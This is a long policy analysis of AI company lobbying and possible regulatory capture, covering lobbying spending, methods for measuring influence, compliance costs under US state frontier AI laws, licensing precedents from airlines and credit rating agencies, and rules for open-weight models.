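OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, an American watchdog group. That was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older technology companies employ far more lobbyists. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology and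 AI companies in the first quarter, 174 of them for Alphabet and Meta.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, by SOMO's count. Other totals are much higher because they include more organisations. Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* reports the technology sector's 2026 figure from a study that covers only organisations declaring at least €1 million. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports €151 million for the whole digital industry in 2025. Because these totals cover different groups of organisations, comparing them across years does not show a trend in spending.

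Lobbying spending doesn't show whether a company succeeded. A company may spend most when it expects to lose, and its total covers every subject on which it lobbies. The totals also don't show whether a company wants more or less regulation, and POGO notes that some AI companies lobby for more oversight. The largest technology companies fought the Digital Markets Act with lobbyists, commissioned studies and advertising, but the EU adopted it in 2022. They did win concessions, which only a comparison of texts can reveal. Apple, for example, had lobbied for exceptions to a duty to open up app stores, and the adopted law included them.

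### Coding who asked for what

Each lobbying request needs at least four labels: who made it, which clause it concerns, whether it would strengthen or weaken the duty, and whom the change would help. The last label is needed to distinguish requests that would weaken a rule from those that would use it to exclude competitors.

"Industry" is too broad a label for the first column. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied submissions on the US government's AI Action Plan in *The People Have Spoken* and found the private sector "far from monolithic". Some groups that appear independent also get money from the companies whose positions they support. During the Digital Markets Act negotiations, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament a letter with voting recommendations on behalf of small businesses. Most of the listed businesses that journalists contacted didn't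 remember signing it. SOMO reports that Google funded the group's EU work. The council replied that it discloses the partnership on its website and helps small businesses speak to policymakers. A coder who attributed the letter to small businesses would have misidentified its source.

Hand-coding thousands of submissions is slow, so researchers use three kinds of software to help.

Text-reuse software looks for nearly identical passages. Tran and colleagues used one version to remove mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send the same letter with small changes. Their program scored each pair of comments by how many characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other, and flagged pairs that were more than 90% similar. The method misses paraphrased requests and also flags legal boilerplate.

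Embedding similarity is meant to catch paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a passage, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The software compares two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. This method can miss small edits that matter a great deal. For example, it would give "report incidents within 15 days" and "report incidents within 90 days" a similarity close to 1.

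Fan and Yao used software to sort revised obligations into editorial and substantive changes, then coded the same obligations by hand without seeing the software's labels. Agreement between the two was 0.137 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the most discussed obligations, 58 had only editorial changes according to the software, compared with 15 according to the hand coding.

*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) also used embeddings to link lobbyists with politicians, comparing lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches. Its best method scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but it was tested against retweets and disclosed meetings because there was no list of true links. Even a correct link might only mean that a politician and a lobby group already agreed.

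Language models can take meaning into account, so they code texts better than either of these methods. When Fan and Yao used a model to judge whether a comment addressed a given obligation, its agreement with human readers was 0.82 on the same scale. But a few wrong labels can change a study's conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. Even the best of those models led to the wrong conclusion on about 31% of the hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by showing a false one. For 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, some combination of model and prompt produced a false one.

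Newer models make fewer errors. Tran and colleagues checked 623 sources that a 2026 model had classified with high confidence and found three mistakes, though the model had been confident about only half of the sources they gave it. Even with a better model, a researcher can reword the prompt until it produces the answer they want. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results, and by having people code a random sample without knowing which side made each request.

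### Forty requests

In January 2026 two campaign groups published an article-by-article comparison of lobbying messages with the European Commission's plan to loosen its digital laws, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). Such a comparison can measure influence only if it includes the requests that failed, because otherwise a company that asked for a hundred changes and got ten would look powerful.

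Lobbying influence can be estimated by counting how many of each group's requests the final rule adopts. Suppose an international body publishes a draft rule on testing frontier models and receives 20 requests for changes from leading developers and 20 from campaign groups. The final text adopts 13 of the developers' requests (65%) and 7 of the campaign groups' (35%).

With only 40 requests, a gap of 30 percentage points could be due to chance. If the 20 successful requests were picked at random, a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would appear about 11% of the time.

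A larger problem appears when the investigator sorts the requests by type.

| Type of request | Developers | Campaign groups |
|---|---|---|
| Technical corrections | 12 of 16 adopted (75%) | 3 of 4 adopted (75%) |
| Changes to a duty | 1 of 4 adopted (25%) | 4 of 16 adopted (25%) |
| All requests | 13 of 20 adopted (65%) | 7 of 20 adopted (35%) |

Within each type of request, the two camps did equally well. The overall gap exists entirely because developers mostly asked for corrections, which the drafters tended to accept from anyone.

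This count doesn't show that the developers lacked influence. Their one successful request to change a duty might have exempted every unreleased model, yet it counts the same as a corrected definition. They might also have shaped the first draft in private, leaving them little to ask for later. Campaign groups may have padded their list with demands they never expected to win. Measuring influence also requires reading the adopted requests and judging how much each one mattered.

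### What would have happened anyway

Drafters revise texts for many reasons, so they might have made a requested change even if nobody had asked for it. Their changes to clauses that few people mentioned give a rough idea of how often this happens.

Fan and Yao matched about 70,000 comments to 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency and checked what became of each obligation in the final text. Obligations that drew five or more commenters changed 69.0% of the time, and the rest changed 51.5% of the time. Most changes were to obligations that no matched comment addressed. Within a single rule, the link between comments and changes was too weak to distinguish from chance. The side commenters took also made little difference, since obligations with at least one opponent changed slightly less often (62.3%) than those with at least one supporter (68.3%).

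A 65% success rate for developers is weaker evidence of influence if drafters revise half of a text unprompted. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because an unprompted revision can go in any direction, while an adopted request goes in the direction the company wanted. The study also leaves out private lobbying, which may explain some of the changes that no commenter requested.

Checking dates is a simpler control. If a clause changed in an internal draft before the company's letter arrived, the letter didn't cause the change. Comparing governments can also help. If companies lobbied one government against a testing duty but not another, and both dropped the duty, the lobbying probably wasn't decisive. Such pairs are rare in AI policy because the same companies lobby almost everywhere and governments copy each other.

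Older research on American agencies, which Tran and colleagues review, reached mixed conclusions. In 1998 Marissa Golden found little sign that business had disproportionate influence over final rules. In 2006 Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, and concluded that agencies moved their rules towards what business commenters wanted but not towards what others wanted. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that roughly two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text, so a citation alone does not show that a comment had influence. Love thinks agencies cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, so that the rule will survive a challenge in court.

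All of this work concerns agencies that must by law invite and consider comments, which the organisers of a summit pledge don't have to do.

### Studies of AI policy itself

Three studies have used news articles, public comments and interviews to look for capture, or elements of it, in AI policy. None of them compares requests with the final text of a rule.

AIAL's news study counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 articles. Its researchers drew up a list of 27 mechanisms to look for, from lobbying and political donations to "playing victim". They chose 25 of the articles from their own collection because those articles dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They had initially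 chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. With so much initial disagreement, another team could easily have reached a different total.

The choice of articles also affected what the team found. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles and 3% of the Reuters stories. The 3% figure can't mean lobbying was rare at the summits, because news articles over-represent what journalists notice, and a chief executive complaining about red tape on stage is easier to notice than a private meeting about a definition. Several of the 27 mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or breaking an existing law, may have nothing to do with changing a rule. AIAL says the study is descriptive and can't show what caused any regulatory outcome. The study is most useful as a checklist of places to look for influence.

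In a November 2026 paper, Tran and colleagues tested a more specific worry, that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. They collected comments on 40 US government notices about AI, most of them too early in the process to have led to a rule. After removing mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments. Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

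This finding is decent evidence against one form of capture in one public channel. But trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as the businesses did, so firms may leave the documented arguments to their associations. Companies that can explain their positions to officials in person also have less need to cite sources. Citation counts don't measure the quality of sources, and the largest category, websites, could include a company's own technical reports. Above all, the study has no data on what regulators did with the evidence.

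Interviews can reveal some of that private contact. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts in government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly about the United States. Experts in 15 of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss. Comparing drafts would miss most of this. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10 and the selective release of information in 9.

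These numbers count the interviews in which a mechanism came up. They don't measure how often companies use it or whether it works. The researchers showed the experts a list of mechanisms, which probably prompted some of the answers. They also didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the people who do the lobbying had no chance to describe it. The interviews took place before most of these rules existed. Even so, most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy.

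The interviewees mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought that AI developers weren't yet seeking protection from competitors through regulation because they hadn't turned their models into successful products, a reason that has since become less convincing. Another said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". That argument doesn't cover companies that adapt existing models on much smaller budgets.

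## Working out who can afford to comply

A compliance cost can keep a company out of a market only if it is large compared with what the company earns or what its investors will provide. A duty that costs every developer $10 million a year would take about 0.03% of a company's revenue if it earns $30 billion and 20% if it earns $50 million.

Revenue is only a rough guide to who can pay. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue may also have $1 billion from investors, so a $10 million compliance cost would be a nuisance. A software firm with the same revenue and a 10% profit margin makes $5 million a year, so the same cost would put it out of business.

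### When an incumbent gains from a cost

A large company that can absorb a cost doesn't necessarily gain from it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm profits from a measure that raises its own costs when the price it can charge for the same amount of output rises by more than its average cost per unit does.

Suppose the $30 billion company sells 100 million subscriptions at $300 a year and has half the market. A new rule makes developers screen their customers for misuse. The company builds its own screening system for $10 million a year, or 10 cents per subscription. Its smaller rivals buy screening from outside at $1 per subscription, so they will sell less unless the price goes up. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the size of the increase depends on how customers and rivals respond:

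price rise = *m* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

Here *m* is the increase in rivals' cost of serving one more customer, and *s* is the leader's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy *e*% less and rivals want to sell *f*% more. If *m* is $1, *s* is 0.5, *e* is 1 and *f* is 2, the price rises by 50 cents. The leader collects an extra $50 million and spends $10 million on screening, so it gains $40 million.

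The result changes if customers can easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as a free open-weight model. If *e* is 10, the price rises by only 9 cents and the leader loses money on the rule. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) shows that rivals' profits can rise too if the price goes up enough, in which case customers bear the full cost of the rule.

A flat annual cost, such as an audit, adds nothing to the cost of serving one more customer. In the formula, *m* is zero, so the price stays the same and the leader is worse off by the cost of the audit. But *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can still gain if the cost drives out a rival or stops one from entering, even when its own fixed costs rise as much as everyone else's.

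Suppose three similar developers each earn $90 million a year before fixed costs of $60 million, which leaves them $30 million. With only two developers, each would earn $160 million before fixed costs. A rule that adds $30 million to everyone's fixed costs leaves all three with no profit, so one quits. The other two then make $70 million each, more than twice what they made before the rule. If nobody quits, all three lose $30 million a year compared with before the rule. This could well happen in AI, where investors often fund years of losses. Anyone who accuses a leader of using fixed costs against its rivals therefore has to identify the companies that would leave or stay out.

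### What a threshold changes

Exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less removes the heaviest burdens.

| Annual revenue | Cost without a threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | Nothing |
| $499 million | 2% | Nothing |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $30 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The exemption also creates a jump in cost. A company whose annual revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million owes the full $10 million. With a 10% profit margin, it needs another $100 million in revenue to cover that. A company that doubles its revenue every year gets there in about three months, so the threshold will hardly affect its plans. One that grows by 5% a year needs almost four years and might prefer to stay below the threshold.

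The leaders' strategy of raising rivals' costs no longer works directly against companies below the threshold, because the leaders pay to comply and the exempt companies don't. A company just below the threshold benefits most, since it can compete with larger companies without paying to comply.

### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on whether technology rules favour large firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It covers companies that process EU residents' personal data, from one-person app developers to Google, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

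Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that websites use for services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they browsed more than 27,000 leading websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15% and a measure of market concentration had risen by 17%. Sites were more likely to keep the top vendors, and the market shares of Google and Facebook grew.

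By the end of 2018 both effects had disappeared overall, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The reason is unclear. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and that growth may simply have resumed. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to their earlier practices when they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. Stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last.

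*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger effects in a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much, so some of the missing apps would have had users.

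But Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected region to use as a comparison. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store, but so did 38–50% of apps from each of six non-EU countries. Either the law changed what developers did worldwide, as the researchers believe, or something else caused some of the exits. They do have other evidence that the law mattered. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that didn't. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

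These results are weaker evidence on whether large firms gained. The apps that left together had only about 3% of the market, so larger developers can't have gained much business when they left. The GDPR also restricted the targeted advertising that paid for many apps, so compliance costs were only part of the problem. AI safety duties don't usually take away a developer's source of income.

Research on venture capital is consistent with the app study. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in European technology ventures with investment in the United States and elsewhere. After May 2018, Europe had fewer deals and raised less money than the comparison regions, and new and data-related ventures did worst. Reports of the size of the effect vary. ITIF (2018), an American think tank critical of the law, cited the first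 version of the study as showing that deals fell by 18% and the money invested by more than 50%. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* cites the published version for a relative fall of 36%.

Comparing regions can exaggerate the damage. If an investor moves $1 million from Berlin to Boston, the gap between Europe and the United States grows by $2 million, though Europe has lost only $1 million. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, a follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues covering 2014 to 2019, offers some sign of such movement. American investors made fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR took effect, and investors turned to ventures closer to home. Joint deals, especially those led by European investors, offset part of the decline.

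### What AI duties cost

Estimates of what AI rules cost range from 0.07% to 17%, mainly because researchers express the cost as a share of very different totals. The lowest figure comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a think tank. It estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models, which it considered the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months to test each model, plus an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

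| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €2 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The compliance cost less than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while the investment grows more than thirtyfold. Compliance cost as a share of investment is therefore about 19 times as high for the smallest model as for the largest, but it is still only 1.34%.

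The Future Society wanted stricter duties, and the total it chose for comparison makes them look cheap because it includes the full price of chips that a developer can reuse for later models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run alone. The same €1 million is between 2% and 3% of that.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives the highest figure, citing a 2021 estimate that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system. That estimate predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so it concerns ordinary AI products, many of which cost far less to build. The European Commission's 2021 assessment estimated that a quality management system would cost about €330,000, which would add about a third to the cost of a €1 million product but less than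 0.02% to the cost of a €2 billion model.

The main public estimate of the work needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act comes from language models. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several models to read the bill and estimate the hours required. Their answers suggest 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. Even at $200 an hour, the upper figure would cost $562,000, about 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. These figures are guesses rather than measurements, and legislators have since amended the bill.

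Official forecasts of compliance time may be too low. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* compares California's official estimate of 120 hours for a new risk assessment with estimates of 400–580 hours generated by two language models.

All these sums are small beside the cost of training a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts the cost of training programmes for 2026's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027. Even the hypothetical $10 million duty would be only 0.3–1% of that projected cost. A company that can fund such a model can probably fund compliance too. But the compliance estimates leave out some potentially larger costs, such as fixing security problems that an audit uncovers, or sales lost while a company waits for approval to release a model.

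*Automated Compliance* (2026) suggests "automatability triggers", which would delay a rule until AI could do much of the work of complying with it. This would help startups by making compliance cheaper, but the public would have to wait for the rule's protection.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois put their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". In California, a company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains. New York uses the same two figures, and Illinois also combines a computing threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because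 developers offer the same models in all three states.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits start in January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

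In New York, even developers below the revenue line must publish reports about their frontier models and tell the state about serious incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These lighter duties fall on well-funded challengers rather than small businesses, because training a frontier model is so expensive.

Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that spent at least $100 million on computing, before legislators agreed to use revenue instead. Under the earlier test, a startup that spent $150 million of its investors' money on computing and had $20 million in revenue would have had to meet all the law's requirements. It is now exempt from most of them, even though its model may be just as dangerous as a larger company's.

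The Illinois audit is probably the most expensive new duty in the three laws. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that first qualifies in 2028 or later will therefore have about three months to hire an auditor. The price will depend on how thorough the audits are. Checking a company's paperwork might be cheap, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for giving auditors deep access to non-public information so that they can test the company's safety claims, which would cost much more.

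### Whether the thresholds will keep protecting small firms

The duties in these laws apply only to the largest developers, so defenders say they can't shut out small ones. Small developers do avoid the direct costs for now, but that protection could weaken if the thresholds come to cover them or if customers demand the same safeguards from exempt companies.

A fixed threshold can come to cover smaller companies without anyone changing the law. With inflation at 3% a year, a limit of $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. Computing thresholds may reach smaller companies faster. If the cost of computing fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $200 million now would cost about $34 million in five years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts advising the state, recommended against using training compute alone. The state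 laws follow that advice for their heaviest duties. A startup whose model crosses the computing threshold avoids those duties until its revenue also passes $500 million.

Officials can also change the thresholds deliberately. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can make rules themselves, while California's process for updating its definitions relies on recommendations to the legislature. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect California's definitions to expand. The duties may grow too. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that New York's governor has raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch".

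So far, though, some of the main changes have helped smaller companies. New York's switch from computing costs to revenue did, and the European Commission says the EU's simplification plans extend some of the relief for small businesses to slightly larger ones.

The law is unlikely to raise prices much for customers. In the earlier example, a leader that passed on the whole $10 million would charge each subscriber 10 cents more. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the RAISE Act also doesn't regulate businesses that merely use AI. Rules aimed at users could spread the burden much more widely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that such rules can be at least as onerous as rules for models, and that they also hurt developers by discouraging customers from adopting AI.

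The duties could more plausibly spread through contracts and procurement. Airia predicts this will happen with the Illinois duties, though it sells AI governance software and so stands to gain if it does. A hospital choosing between an audited leader and an exempt challenger might ask the challenger for an audit too. The challenger would then have to pay for an audit the law doesn't require or lose the sale. Johnson and colleagues found a similar pattern after the GDPR: websites kept the largest vendors and dropped smaller ones, perhaps because the large ones seemed legally safer. Tender documents from 2028 on should show whether large customers have started asking exempt developers for the same audits.

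## Examining licences, approved evaluators and open-weight models

A compliance cost keeps out only companies that can't pay it, but a licence can also stop a well-funded company, because a challenger that has met every requirement still has to wait for approval. Whether a licensing rule shuts out competitors depends mostly on what it forbids, who decides on applications, what criteria they use, how long they take and who may object.

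### Where a licence can exclude a challenger

Requiring a licence to train a model is harder on newcomers than requiring one to release it. A newcomer waiting for permission to train has no model to show investors, whereas an incumbent can keep selling its existing models. Some licensing laws also give established firms their first licence automatically, so only newcomers have to qualify for it.

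The people who decide whether to approve models may have ties to the incumbents. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson predicts that an American agency for approving models would take its expert advisers from non-profits funded by Anthropic's investors. That would be a good reason to make advisers declare their interests, though shared funding doesn't show that the advisers would favour Anthropic.

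A requirement such as years of safe operation can exclude challengers because only established firms can meet it. Vague criteria are also risky because officials can interpret them differently for different applicants. If a test and its pass mark are published, a challenger at least knows what to aim for.

Delay matters most when some developers have to wait longer than others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a new law requires a six-month review of each model. If the leader and the challenger both wait six months, the gap stays at four months. If the leader's model was already on sale when the law took effect, the gap grows to ten months. Even an equal wait can hurt the challenger more if it has nothing else to sell.

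A refused applicant needs somewhere to appeal, but if competitors can also object to an application, they can delay it.

### Forty years without a new trunk airline

American airline licensing had nearly all of these faults. From 1938, an airline needed a certificate from what became the Civil Aeronautics Board for each interstate route. The sixteen large airlines already flying got theirs automatically. A newcomer had to prove that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue at hearings that it would take their passengers.

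Between 1950 and 1974 the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies to enter the scheduled airline business, and it granted none. World Airways applied in 1967 to offer low-fare flights between New York and Los Angeles. The board took more than six years to consider the application, then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date. The board admitted some small regional airlines, but no new major long-distance airline in the forty years before Congress ended the system in 1978.

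Airlines that flew only within California or Texas didn't need the board's permission, and in the early 1970s they charged roughly half as much as licensed airlines for flights of similar length. This price gap is better evidence of harm than the refusals alone, because the board might have had good reasons to refuse.

Congress abolished the market licence for airlines but kept the Federal Aviation Administration's separate safety licence. Flying continued to get safer, so the market licence had not been necessary for safety. An AI licence could likewise require developers to show that a model is safe without requiring them to show that the public needs another one.

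### A list of approved rating agencies

A rule can also exclude competitors by controlling who may do the checking. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good credit ratings. To stop brokers from relying on bogus agencies, it accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized" agencies, and its staff gave that status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

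The SEC didn't define the term, but its staff mainly asked whether investors across the country already relied on an agency's ratings. A new agency could hardly attract those investors until its ratings counted for regulatory purposes. Evaluators in the invented Northgate case faced the same circular problem.

The SEC added four more agencies over the next 17 years, but mergers had reduced the list to the original three by the end of 2000. In 2006 Congress replaced the informal list with a registration system that gave the SEC 90 days to act on an application. About ten agencies are now registered, but the original three still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings. They also led the market before 1975, so the list can't explain all of their dominance. The SEC had its own reason for the list, so the case shows that a rule can protect incumbents for decades without anyone having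 captured it.

### Duties that an open-weight developer can't meet

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer meet some duties that it could meet while running the model on its own servers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that people who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power.

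| Duty | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Possible | Possible |
| Publish a report on risks | Possible | Possible |
| Protect the weights from theft | Possible | Only until release |
| Monitor users | Possible | Only on the developer's own service |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | The developer can only stop offering the download |

Requiring the last two duties for every copy would in effect ban open-weight models. This is presumably why Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, fear that legislators could ban open source "inadvertently or intentionally".

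California's legislature faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. An early version required developers to be able to shut down a model completely. After open-source developers objected, legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. The change made the duty possible to meet, but would have left nobody responsible for shutting down the other copies. The governor later vetoed the bill.

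It may be better to require more of developers before release, while they still control the model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the retrained model stayed below the company's own threshold for high risk. An open-weight challenger could run the same kind of test if it could find the specialists.

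### From Altman's licence to limits on Chinese models

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked US senators for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also said that new rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source models. That July, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors published a fuller proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and enforcement powers that might include requiring a licence to deploy or even develop frontier models. Some of the co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but one worked at Cohere, a challenger to those companies, and many were academics.

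Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the open-source AI group fast.ai, replied the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, because its safety depends on how people use it. He concluded that regulators would end up restricting access to the models, which would concentrate power in the few companies allowed to have them. He proposed regulating harmful uses instead. Ball's reply to this kind of argument is that if one model helps criminals commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police can't deal with them one at a time, and the developer is better placed to prevent them.

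OpenAI's position then changed. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" in a submission to the White House. It suggested that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese-made models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. In May, Altman told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

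OpenAI had turned against a licence that would have bound it, while asking for limits on a competitor. It had a security argument for those limits, since Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data, but this applies mainly to DeepSeek's own app. An American company that runs the downloaded model on its own servers doesn't send its data to China. The weights could still contain hidden flaws, which would be a reason to test weights from any country.

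Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggested regulating large companies instead of particular models. They objected to thresholds based on training compute mainly because these already missed capable models. For example, OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. They proposed a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research, which would cover five to ten American firms.

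This would spare small open-weight developers, including any that built a dangerous model cheaply. It would cover a large company that publishes weights, such as Meta, which could meet duties about its internal security and procedures. But those procedures wouldn't protect anyone from a model whose weights were already public. A regulator that deals with only a few firms may also come to share their outlook, and Ball acknowledges that regulating companies this way requires safeguards against capture.

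### Open weights in the 2026 proposals

In 2026 the closest thing to an American AI licence is government approval of model releases, which is officially voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat such requests as optional. The think tank often criticises Trump, but its account of these events is persuasive.

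In August the White House completed a framework for these reviews but didn't publish it. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the White House asks developers under this framework to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which probably means those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies and officials may disagree about what counts as "most advanced", and because the framework is secret, a challenger can't find out in advance whether its model qualifies.

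Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the framework exempts open-weight models, although officials told companies they might include them later. The burden therefore falls on the leading closed developers but not on many of their challengers, which is the opposite of what the capture argument predicts. Mitchell also notes that Nvidia is a major American developer of open-weight models and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. The timing alone doesn't show that lobbying produced the exemption, but if it did, this would be a case of weakening capture by a company outside the three leading labs.

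The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of several bills before Congress, would license evaluators instead of models. The largest developers, roughly five companies according to the Canary Institute commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, would have to hire a licensed evaluator to assess their safety measures at least every six months. They could release models without waiting for the evaluator's approval. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

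Under the bill, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods and staff are adequate. It would not have to be well known already, a requirement that was the worst feature of the SEC's list. Government auditors would report every year on whether there were enough evaluators and what kept new ones out. But the bill sets no deadline for deciding an evaluator's application. A company that newly reaches the top tier would have 90 days to hire an evaluator or face fines of up to $1 million a day, even if every evaluator were busy. The EU code makes an exception for that case.

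The evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A challenger's model that did much the same as existing ones might seem to add little benefit, and so might fail at a level of risk that officials had accepted in the first model of its kind. The airline board's "necessity" test had a similar bias. Since only the largest developers would face the evaluators' assessment, it would affect few challengers at first.

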